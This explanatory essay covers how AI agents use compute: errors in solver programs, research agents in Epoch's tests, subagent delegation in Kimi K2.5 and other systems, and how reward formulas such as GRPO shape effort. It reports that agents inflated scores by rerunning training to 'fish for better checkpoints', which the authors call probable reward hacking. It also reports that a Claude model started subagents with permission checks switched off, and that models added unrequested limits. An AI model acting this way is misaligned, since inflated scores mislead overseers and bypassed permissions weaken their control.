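A program optimizes the objective in its code, including any mistakes. Suppose the agent writes "at most one machine" for each job instead of "exactly one". The solver then leaves all 30 jobs unassigned and reports a finishing time of zero, with a valid proof that nothing could be faster. *OptArgus* (2026) gives this kind of weakened rule as a typical error, along with reversed signs that turn an objective into its opposite. The local search is a weaker method than the solver, but it would have been safe from this mistake because it only moves and swaps jobs and can't drop one.

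Some mistakes are harder to notice than an empty schedule. Suppose the user mentioned that the 58-minute job needs a graphics card, which only machine D has, and the model left this out of the program. The 235-minute schedule puts that job on machine A, where it can't run. Swapping all of A's jobs with all of D's gives a valid schedule that also takes 235 minutes, so a tester who checks only whether the finishing time is correct will pass the faulty program. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) found four real cases like this in DeepSeek V4 Flash's output, where the program misrepresented the problem but got the right number by coincidence.

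Peran and colleagues cite an estimate that pure coding errors, the kind an error message can help fix, make up only 21% to 31% of failures. Programs that encode the wrong problem usually run without crashing. On a set of retail problems with hand-checked answers, a Claude Opus model's programs produced a solution 72% of the time, but only 23% represented the problem correctly. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 91% and 0.5%.

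Newer models still make these mistakes. *OR-License* (2026) tested eleven models on planning projects that started from business requirements, and implementation errors were the largest category for only two models. Misstated fixed constraints made up 43% of Claude Opus 5's errors, and 69% of Grok 4.6's errors concerned the objective or how the program handled uncertainty. The mix of errors depends on the test as well as the model. In *FrontierOR* (2026), which covers very large optimization problems, implementation errors were Claude Fable 5's largest category, at 32%.

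Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, traced where such mistakes come from. They had three models write programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, either with a handwritten search in Python or with a solver. When GPT-5.3-Codex wrote its own search, 19% of the answers it returned failed the check, compared with 11% when it used the solver from Python. They then examined the twelve problems on which solver programs most often returned impossible answers. In every case they examined, the model had mistranslated the description, often by dropping one or two rules from a long text and sometimes by solving a famous problem that it had recognized in place of the one described.

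Asking for more efficient programs made the typical program only 3% to 12% faster at best. Some programs became less reliable because the models had replaced a complete search with an approximation or added limits they hadn't proved. With the solver, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct answers fell from 44% to 37%. Wang and colleagues also found that models often gave their programs a time limit without being asked, and had to forbid this to keep the comparison fair. At least in this setting, these habits made the models' searches smaller.

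One way to catch a rule missing from a program is to change the rule in the problem and check whether the answer changes. If the user says that the graphics card is in machine B instead of D, and the program returns the same schedule, the program probably omits the rule about the card. Peran and colleagues report that a system built on this idea raised the share of correct programs from 23% to 31% for the Claude Opus model, which left 69% incorrect.

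An objective that people supply can be faulty too. In the word game that He and colleagues used, players are idle most of the time, so one of the metrics can give a high score to a model that assigns little probability to the rare moments when a player acts. Those are the moments of interest, so He and colleagues included a second metric that counts only them.

### When each attempt is expensive

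The scheduling program succeeds partly because checking a schedule takes almost no time. In AI research, checking an idea may require training a model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors used for AI). Each agent had to invent a training method to beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

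The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time and gained little. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method also slowed training. After accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains outside the task, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both agents spent part of their budget repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, which raised their reported scores without improving the method. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is best-of-n sampling applied to random variation between runs. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, and more runs will raise it further. Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking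 but leave open how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

Too few attempts only partly explain the poor results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorized the human paper but still failed to match it. Astra got the best score of any agent by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Good search requires carrying out each option correctly before scoring it, and Owen and Bye conclude that execution remains a bottleneck along with ideas.

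A larger budget can also help little when each attempt uses few resources. In *Codoku*, doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's limits on time, money and model calls let it solve only eight more of the large puzzles. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), agents had to learn a hidden judge's preferences by submitting work for scoring. They generally improved when they could submit more, but by default they didn't use their whole budget. Claude Fable 5 did best with small budgets and gained nothing from the largest one.

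Agents do much better at research when they have a quick and reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and was scored on public benchmarks. Epoch's budget would have paid for about 6,000 such attempts. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized against, which is some evidence that they did more than exploit flaws in the score.

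## Agents that delegate to subagents and copies of themselves

A scheduling program can check a thousand schedules in a moment, but it can't read a contract or judge which of two essays is better argued. When every option needs that kind of judgement, an agent can have its program call a language model, or use a tool that starts subagents. Each subagent can reason, search and run code, and start further subagents if the scaffold allows it. One decision to delegate can therefore lead to far more compute use than one decision to write a loop.

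### What delegation adds and what it costs

Suppose a user asks an agent with a 200,000-token context window to compare 60 reports of 10,000 tokens each. The agent can hold at most 20 reports at a time, so it has to summarize or delete what it read earlier. If it instead starts 60 subagents that each read one report in an empty context window and send back 200 tokens, it has only 12,000 tokens of findings to compare. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, gives a similar reason for using subagents in its announcement of Kimi's "Agent Swarm" feature. The company says that summarizing to free up space loses details and makes later reasoning worse.

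The subagents can also work at the same time. If each of 60 reports takes two minutes, one agent needs two hours, while 60 subagents finish in about the time the slowest one takes.

Delegation can also supply more samples. If ten subagents attempt the same problem independently and the orchestrator can recognize the best answer, this is best-of-n sampling with $n=10$. An orchestrator that divides a problem well can gain much more, just as testing one switch at a time beat testing random combinations.

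Delegation usually takes more compute in total. Each of the 60 subagents needs instructions and tool descriptions, and if these take 3,000 tokens, they add 180,000 tokens to the 600,000 in the reports. But splitting a long run into short ones can save compute, because an agent's whole history normally goes back into the model at every step. Before any discount for repeated text, an agent that takes 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each one feeds the model about 10 million tokens, while ten agents that take 10 steps each feed it 1.1 million. The saving depends on the short runs actually replacing the long one.

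In practice, teams of agents tend to do more work than a single agent. Anthropic reported in June 2025, in a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the improvement was strongly linked to token use. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it up.

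### Training Kimi K2.5 to delegate

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), published in February, describes how the company trained a model to run a team. Training works as follows:

1. The developers take earlier snapshots of the model and freeze their parameters. These frozen copies serve as the subagents. To save compute, training begins with small subagents and moves to larger ones later.
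2. The orchestrator gets one tool that creates a subagent with a name and instructions, and another that assigns it a task.
3. The orchestrator attempts a task that an agent working alone would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources. The prompt doesn't tell it to delegate.
4. The subagents work in parallel, and their answers come back to the orchestrator like any other tool output.
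5. The training algorithm scores the attempt and adjusts only the orchestrator.

Freezing the subagents makes it easier to assign credit. The final answer doesn't show which subagents did their part well, so training all of them on it would reward some bad work and penalize some good work. With frozen subagents, the orchestrator only has to learn how to use workers whose abilities stay the same.

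The reward for an attempt $y$ at task $x$ has three terms:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ depends on the share of subtasks the subagents complete, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on $r_{\text{perf}}$.

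Moonshot added the bonus for starting subagents because the orchestrator otherwise tended to end up doing everything alone, which the company calls *serial collapse*. Suppose an orchestrator solves 30% of its tasks alone but only 25% when it first tries to delegate, because it writes poor instructions. If only success counts, training makes it delegate less, and it never gets the practice that might have raised its success rate to 50%. A bonus of 0.1 for delegating raises the average reward of those early attempts from 0.25 to 0.35, so training makes them more common.

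The bonus encourages *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents to collect the bonus without dividing the work usefully. The finishing term counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. This is only a partial remedy because a subagent can easily finish a pointless subtask, but fading both bonuses to zero eventually removes the incentive to collect either one.

#### Counting critical steps

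Moonshot limited how long an attempt could run by counting *critical steps*. It divides an attempt into stages $t=1,\dots,T$. In each stage the orchestrator takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may start a group of subagents. Only the slowest subagent in the group counts:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step alone, then one step that starts three subagents, which take 4, 9 and 6 steps, and then one step to combine their results:

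| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Subagents' steps | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4, 9 and 6 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 19 = 20 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Whole attempt | 3 | 19 | 12 | 22 |

If the orchestrator had done the subagents' work itself, it would have needed about 21 steps, all of them critical. Delegating cuts the number of critical steps to 12, so a limit on critical steps encourages the orchestrator to divide the work evenly. But if it started ten more subagents in the second stage, each taking nine steps, the attempt would use 112 steps in total and still only 12 critical steps.

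Counting critical steps penalizes an orchestrator for delay but not for compute. *Kimi K2.5* points out that needless subagents bring little benefit, because they don't shorten the slowest branch. They also bring no penalty as long as they don't lengthen it. Moonshot separately trained the model to give shorter answers, but the step count doesn't discourage an orchestrator from starting fifty subagents where five would do.

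Moonshot's testing limits also allow a lot of compute. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. A team of 100 subagents, the largest mentioned in Kimi's announcement, could therefore take 10,000 steps in a single stage while adding only 100 to the critical count.

#### What Moonshot gained

As training went on, the orchestrator ran more subagents in parallel and its accuracy rose. Moonshot compared the team with the same model working alone. WideSearch asks an agent to fill in a large table from the web and scores it by item-level F1, which combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries that it found. The team scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the model alone. It also reached any given score 3 to 4.5 times sooner, with the largest speedup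 at the highest target. On a test that Moonshot designed for parallel work, the team scored 58.3%, compared with 41.6% for the model alone.

The gain on BrowseComp is even larger, from 60.6% to 78.4%, but most of it may come from having more room in the context window. Working alone, the model automatically failed any task on which it ran out of room. When Moonshot let it clear its history and continue, it scored 74.9%. That change alone recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points, leaving 3.5 for everything else a team adds.

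### Delegating several levels deep

Kimi's subagents don't start subagents of their own. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested deeper chains of delegation in *Recursive Language Models*. They store a long prompt as a variable in a Python session and show the model only its length and a short preview. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a model on any number of them. These calls go to an ordinary language model when there is one level of delegation, but with two or more levels they can go to models that have a Python session and can make calls themselves.

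A loop can make thousands of calls, whereas an agent that delegates in the ordinary way, by writing out every assignment, soon runs out of room. One of the tests requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, too many to write an assignment for each, but a loop over them takes a few lines. An easier test only requires labelling each entry and adding up the labels.

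| Set-up | GPT-5 on pairs | GPT-5 on single entries | Qwen3-Coder on single entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Python session, no calls to models | 43.9 | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| One level of delegation | 58.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 |

When GPT-5 delegated to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, adding levels of delegation helped a lot on tasks about pairs of entries but barely helped on tasks about single entries. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker open model, did worse with two or three levels than with one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which occur in more places when the subagents also write code.

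Delegation didn't always raise costs. On pairs, GPT-5 averaged $0.69 per task with Python alone and $0.39 with three levels of delegation. But costs varied widely. On single entries with two levels, the average was $1.10 and the standard deviation $3.25, so a few runs must have cost many times the average. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical run was cheaper than a typical run of the model alone, but that runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average. They leave the problem of exploding costs to future work.

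In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of this work with two other open models and got worse results from deeper delegation. Working alone, DeepSeek V3.2 found a phrase hidden in a long text every time, in 3.6 seconds on average. With one level of delegation, it succeeded 85% of the time and took 89 seconds, and with two levels, it succeeded 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. In one failed run, the system returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of the "magic numbers" in the text that it was asked to find. In other runs, it kept starting new calls to check answers it already had.

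Each of Wang's conditions covers only 20 questions, and one of the gains is doubtful. On the test of single entries, one level of delegation raised DeepSeek's score from zero to 42%, but according to Wang's notes, the model working alone had found the answers in an early run and written them in the wrong format. But the slowdowns are too large to be chance. These systems took nearly a hundred times as long on a task that one search command could finish, and did worse.

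### Recursive Agent Optimization

None of the models in these comparisons had been trained to work in such a chain. Gandhi and colleagues, who built the crafting-game agent that can launch copies of itself, trained models to do so. Each attempt at a task produces a tree, with the original agent at the root, its copies below it, and their copies below them. Unlike Moonshot, Gandhi and colleagues use the same trainable model at every position (or *node*) in the tree, so it learns both to delegate work and to do the work it receives.

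Every node gets its own reward. If $s(X)$ is between 0 and 1 and measures success on task $X$, and $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks that the node hands out, the reward is

$$R(X)=s(X)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c\in C(X)}s(c).$$

The second term is a bonus for delegating well, and it is zero if the node delegates nothing. In the crafting game, a program can check whether each subagent made its item. In the other tests, a language model judges the subagents' work.

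The bonus depends on the share of subtasks that succeed, not on their number. With $\lambda=0.4$, an agent that completes its own task and has three of its four subtasks succeed gets $1+0.4\times 0.75=1.3$. The bonus can never exceed 0.4, so it can't make up for the reward of 1 lost by failing the main task. If the bonus depended on the number of successes instead, an agent could fail its own task, start ten subagents on trivial jobs and get $0.4\times 10=4$. It would get only 2.2 for completing its task with three successful subagents.

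Gandhi and colleagues tried both versions. When the bonus depended on the number of successes, the agent launched more and more subagents on easy and unnecessary jobs, each training step took longer, and the agent's success rate collapsed after about 40 steps. When the bonus depended on the share of successes, training stayed stable. The share-based bonus still rewards an agent for delegating one easy job that it could have done itself, but delegating nine more adds no further reward.

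Subagents can greatly outnumber the agents that start them, so the bottom of the tree could dominate training. To prevent this, Gandhi and colleagues give each level the same total weight. If there is one root, four agents on the next level and twenty below them, the root counts for as much as the twenty together. In a version of the experiment with 100 training steps, the agent solved 89% of the test tasks. It solved 75% without this weighting, 79% when every subagent received the root's reward, and 61% with both changes.

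For the crafting game, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on medium tasks, where making the target item takes 4 to 6 crafting stages. They then tested it on easy tasks with 2 or 3 stages and hard ones with 7 to 9. The agent could delegate up to six levels deep in training and twelve in testing, where it reached ten. The other two tests were DeepDive, a set of research questions that require chains of web searches, and a set of questions about very long game transcripts.

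| Test | Score alone | Score with delegation | Steps, alone / delegating | Seconds, alone / delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% | 100% | 11 / 21 | 6.6 / 8.8 |
| Crafting, medium | 87% | 98% | 60 / 109 | 38 / 21 |
| Crafting, hard | 20% | 88% | 252 / 694 | 180 / 73 |
| Long transcripts | 0.20 | 0.32 | 7 / 62 | 13 / 175 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 5 / 121 | 13 / 233 |

The steps and times cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded (or, for the transcripts, earned some credit). The success rate on hard crafting tasks is the most striking result, because neither agent had trained on any. Even the hard tasks fit easily in the lone agent's context window, so the window's size doesn't explain the difference in success rates. When Gandhi and colleagues cut the window to 8,000 tokens, the lone agent solved no hard tasks and the delegating agent still solved 88%. Some of the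 difference may come from better training, though, because every subtask gave the delegating agent another, often easier, problem to learn from.

Delegation saved time only when subtasks could run in parallel. In the crafting game, 84% of subagent calls ran concurrently, compared with 1.6% in DeepDive, where each search depends on the last. The delegating agent adjusted somewhat to the task, going about three levels deep on DeepDive questions that both agents could answer and four on those that only it could. Even so, on the questions both answered, it took 23 times as many steps as the other agent for no benefit.

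### How well models delegate

Starting subagents is easier than giving them useful work and making sense of their answers. Gao, Jin and colleagues (*SwarmBench*, 2026) tested these skills in ten models on 400 tasks, including downloading files, diagnosing software failures and writing long surveys. They hid part of each task from the orchestrator and barred it from using tools or answering directly, so it had to delegate. It could choose its subagents from a pool of cheaper models.

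GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, with an average score of 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. The best model working alone averaged 24.4, but the comparison is unfair because only the cheaper models were tested alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both ways, and averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. It scored lower as an orchestrator than alone on two of the eight kinds of task, downloading files and diagnosing failures.

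Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained specifically to delegate, ran the most subagents at once but came ninth out of ten in accuracy. It also sped up less than Gemini 3 Flash, which ran fewer subagents. How much a model delegates is therefore a poor guide to how much it gains from delegating. These results don't show that Kimi's training failed, because Gao and colleagues used a different scaffold from the one in which Kimi learned to delegate.

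The models were generally better at dividing and assigning work than at combining the results. Gao and colleagues used a language model to judge each part of the process, and it consistently gave combining results lower marks. A weak orchestrator can therefore receive good work from its subagents and fail to make use of it. Notes from earlier runs raised GPT-5.4's score on four selected tasks by 0.3 to 6.5 points. The most useful notes described what each subagent model was good at.

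### Single agents against teams

The newest models seem to gain more from working in teams. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 compares a single agent with several team designs on BrowseComp. The table also includes corrected results for Claude Opus 4.6 from an earlier Anthropic system card and results for Claude Opus 4.8 from a table in R&D World (2026).

| Model | One agent | Best team | Share of errors removed |
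|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

The three comparisons may have used different team designs and token limits, so the trend is only suggestive. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation, a team of five Mythos 5 agents scored 7.9 points higher than a single agent and reached a 60% pass rate 3.2 times faster.

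Anthropic found that the teams used more tokens than single agents. On ProgramBench, each agent could use a million tokens, so the team of five had five times the budget of one agent. The limits on BrowseComp were closer to equal. Ten agents with a million tokens each scored 4.2 points higher there than one agent with ten million, which suggests that the team's advantage didn't come only from a larger budget.

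The design of the team also matters. In the slowest design, the orchestrator had to wait for every subagent in a round to finish, and each new subagent had to learn about the problem from scratch. Teams did better when the agents kept their memory and sent each other messages while they worked. But the team of ten was faster than a single agent mainly on hard BrowseComp questions. On questions that earlier Claude models usually got right, the team typically took longer, because coordination took more time than parallel work saved.

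More searching can also uncover more flaws in a test, as it does in best-of-n sampling. When Anthropic rechecked Opus 4.6's results on a 1,266-question test with a better detector, it found 3 more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run and 11 more in the team's run. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, the team still got 8 right. The team's higher count of unintended solutions is what one would expect, but the numbers are small.

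Teams of agents compare less favourably with single agents in studies that hold the budget fixed. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) notes that a team of a planner, an actor and a critic makes two or three model calls per step, while a single agent makes one. Many comparisons ignore this difference, which gives the team more compute. When both made the same number of calls, the team had no advantage. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents did as well as teams or better across three model families.

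That paper explains the result with the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a subagent has read, and $M$ the message it sends back. The message depends on the answer only through what the subagent read, so

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes, and it may contain less. The theorem is about the information available, however, and a model may be unable to use everything in a long text. GPT-5 scored close to zero on pairs of entries although the whole list fitted easily in its context window.

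*PACE* (2026) reviews why studies that give teams and single agents equal budgets disagree. With 100 thinking tokens, teams that debate their answers led single agents by 7.7 percentage points, but limits that tight cut off the reasoning of both. Single agents led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. On coding and terminal tasks, where one step depends on the last, coordination and the spread of errors hold teams back when a single agent is already capable.

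These findings are compatible with the system cards. Splitting a fixed budget among agents mostly loses information when a question fits comfortably in one context window, but on a task involving hundreds of web pages, a team can make good use of a larger budget where a single agent might not. Capping each agent's budget therefore does little to restrain a system that can add agents, so limiting the system's optimization requires a cap on the total budget of all the agents in the tree.

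### Do models delegate without a push?

Moonshot had to reward its orchestrator for starting subagents before it learned to use them well, but Gandhi and colleagues often didn't need such a bonus. They set it to zero for the crafting game and DeepDive, and explain that the untrained agent already solved a few crafting tasks with some delegation. For the long transcripts, where they trained a different model, they used a bonus of $\lambda=0.4$ to get delegation started. How readily a model delegates at first thus depends on the model and the task.

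Most experiments also hint that the model should delegate, and SwarmBench required its orchestrator to do so. Zhang and colleagues' system prompt tells the model how to call other models, and adding worked examples changed how GPT-5 first divided up a task. Moonshot's training prompts didn't ask for parallel work, but the tool description used in testing encourages the model to launch several agents at once "whenever possible".

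Recent commercial models need less prompting to delegate. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating without being told to. Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5.2 includes advice for developers whose sessions start too many subagents. While monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic caught the model exceeding its permissions by starting subagents with permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.

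A user who sees an agent start twenty subagents unasked can't tell whether it worked out that they would help or learned the habit from a training bonus that later fell to zero. Kimi K2.5's training shows that such behaviour can arise without anyone giving the model a goal of optimizing harder. The model may still reason about each case, since the final stage of training rewarded it only for results.

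The critical-steps limit suggests a way to test whether Kimi K2.5 mainly follows habits from training or weighs up the task as a whole. If it mainly follows habits, it should start about as many subagents whether each costs the user ten dollars or one cent, but it should react to a tight deadline. If it weighs up the whole task, it should respond to both the cost and the deadline.

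## How training sets the amount of effort an agent spends

A reward that counts only results does not penalize an agent for any of the resources it uses, including tokens, attempts and machine time. An agent trained on such a reward can learn to use a lot of them, even though nobody intended it to. Moonshot limited how long Kimi K2.5's orchestrator could take but did not penalize it for using extra subagents.

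### When extra attempts are free

Suppose an agent is learning to fix bugs. Each attempt passes the tests with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if at least one attempt passes. If it makes $n$ attempts, it succeeds with probability $1-0.7^n$, so the last attempt adds $0.3\times 0.7^{\,n-1}$ to the probability of success.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last attempt | Reward after a charge of 0.05 per attempt |
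|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.3000 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 0.2100 | 0.4100 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 0.1029 | 0.5599 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.0720 | 0.5819 |
| 6 | 88.2% | 0.0504 | 0.5824 |
| 7 | 91.8% | 0.0353 | 0.5676 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.0003 | −0.0008 |

With no penalty per attempt, every extra attempt raises the expected reward, so the best policy uses as many as the scaffold allows. With a penalty of 0.05 per attempt, the sixth attempt is the last worth making, because it adds 0.0504 to the expected reward and the seventh adds only 0.0353.

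Training can teach the agent to make more attempts without the agent doing this arithmetic. Early in training, some of its runs stop after two attempts and others go on to five. The longer runs succeed 83% of the time and the shorter ones 51%, so training reinforces the longer runs more often. The advantage of another attempt shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Going from 19 attempts to 20 raises the success rate by about 0.03 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise during training, so a real agent might settle well below the cap.

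An agent charged for each attempt during training may learn a habit of making six attempts instead of learning to weigh costs. If it then works for a user to whom each attempt costs 0.10, it will still make six, although it should stop after four.

These figures assume that the agent fixes the number of attempts in advance, as it does when it starts several subagents at once. An agent that makes one attempt at a time and sees each result should continue until it succeeds, which takes 3.3 attempts on average. Even after five failures, a sixth attempt has a 30% chance of working, so its expected gain is 0.3, against a penalty of 0.05. The sixth attempt adds little in the table because one of the first five has usually worked already.

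A sequential agent should give up only if it comes to doubt that the task is possible. Suppose half of all the bugs are impossible to fix. After $k$ failures, the chance that the current bug is fixable has fallen to

$$\frac{0.7^k}{1+0.7^k}.$$

After four failures it is 19%, so a fifth attempt is worth 0.058, which is still more than the penalty for trying. After five failures it is 14%, so a sixth attempt is worth 0.043, which is less than the penalty, and the agent should stop. Without a penalty, even a one-in-a-million chance of success justifies another attempt, so an agent that was never penalized for trying during training has had no reason to learn when to give up.

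### Answers that grow because of a formula

Written reasoning is effort of this kind, since a model rewarded only for correct answers loses nothing by thinking longer. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of the reasoning model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in early 2025. DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training as its reasoning improved, and many people took the length as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its own work.

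Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, questioned this reading. They ran the model that DeepSeek had started from and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but the reflection did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. They also found that a quirk in the training formula could cause part of the growth in length.

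The formula belongs to an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, is positive for answers that did better than average and negative for those that did worse.
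4. It divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer, and uses the result to make each of those tokens more or less likely.

If $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $|o_i|$ is its length, the weight on each of its tokens is

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\cdot\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives these weights:

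| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

A 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token one does. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more than long ones, and the model's wrong answers get longer. Among right answers, training favours the short ones.

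Learning from incorrect answers seems to affect overall output length more than learning from correct ones. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from correct answers.

This escalation doesn't require a goal. The reward has no term for length, and responses can grow even if the model doesn't register the growth and the extra text doesn't help. The developers didn't intend it either. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older training algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried the step over from pretraining, where dividing by length does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

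Liu and colleagues measured the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths with the original formula and with a corrected one, which removes the divisions by length and standard deviation. Under both formulas, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With the original formula, they kept growing after progress had slowed, while the corrected formula limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on test questions. The model reasoned about as well either way. Because answers lengthened under both formulas, the original formula explains only part of the lengthening. The rest is what we would expect if longer reasoning earned more reward and carried no penalty, as in the bug-fixing example.

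Developers now know about the problem. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, presents the corrected formula as one of three named repairs to GRPO. The formula in *Kimi K2.5* avoids the bias differently, by dividing by the total number of tokens in all the answers, so a long wrong answer gets the same penalty per token as a short one.

### Habits that spread alongside success

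Training can also spread a wasteful habit because it happens to accompany a useful one. Suppose that 40% of a coding agent's runs are careful, and that 60% of the careful runs succeed but only 30% of the careless ones do. Suppose also that every careful run, but no careless one, starts an extra subagent that contributes nothing. If the developers train the agent on its successful runs, 57% of those runs will contain the useless subagent. The habit has grown from 40% to 57% in one round, although the subagent had no effect on the results.

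*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait $z$ changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is how strongly training reinforces each run and $\bar w$ is its average. In the example, the covariance is 0.072 and the average success rate is 0.42, so the habit grows by 0.17. The formula depends on whether the trait and the reward go together, and takes no account of why.

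The paper tests this in a toy setting where a simple policy chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action, and a separate trait is correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. The trait could not spread if no action displayed it.

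So a developer who notices that an agent starts too many subagents can't conclude that the extra ones ever helped it in training. The last result also implies that selection can only amplify effort that the agent already shows some of the time. This is why Moonshot needed a bonus to get its orchestrator to delegate often enough to learn from doing so.

### Charging for tokens

The most direct remedy is a *length penalty*, which subtracts a little reward for each token. *EFRame* (2025) points out that this can go wrong when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because length alone then determines which ones training encourages.

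Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token and the model gives four wrong answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. Their rewards are −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 and −0.08. GRPO divides the tiny differences between these rewards by their standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of +1.34. A right answer gets only +1 in a group where half the answers are right and all have the same length, so the algorithm reinforces the short wrong answer more strongly. A model that trains on many questions it can't yet answer could therefore learn to give up quickly.

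Under a *token budget*, an answer above a certain length earns no reward. Moonshot had found that budgets set separately for each problem made its models more concise, but that models trained under rigid budgets often couldn't make good use of more tokens when they were later allowed to reason for longer. They fell back on the same short reasoning even for hard problems. *Kimi K2.5* calls this *length-overfitting*. Like the agent that always makes six attempts, these models had learned to spend a fixed amount of effort instead of adjusting it to the problem.

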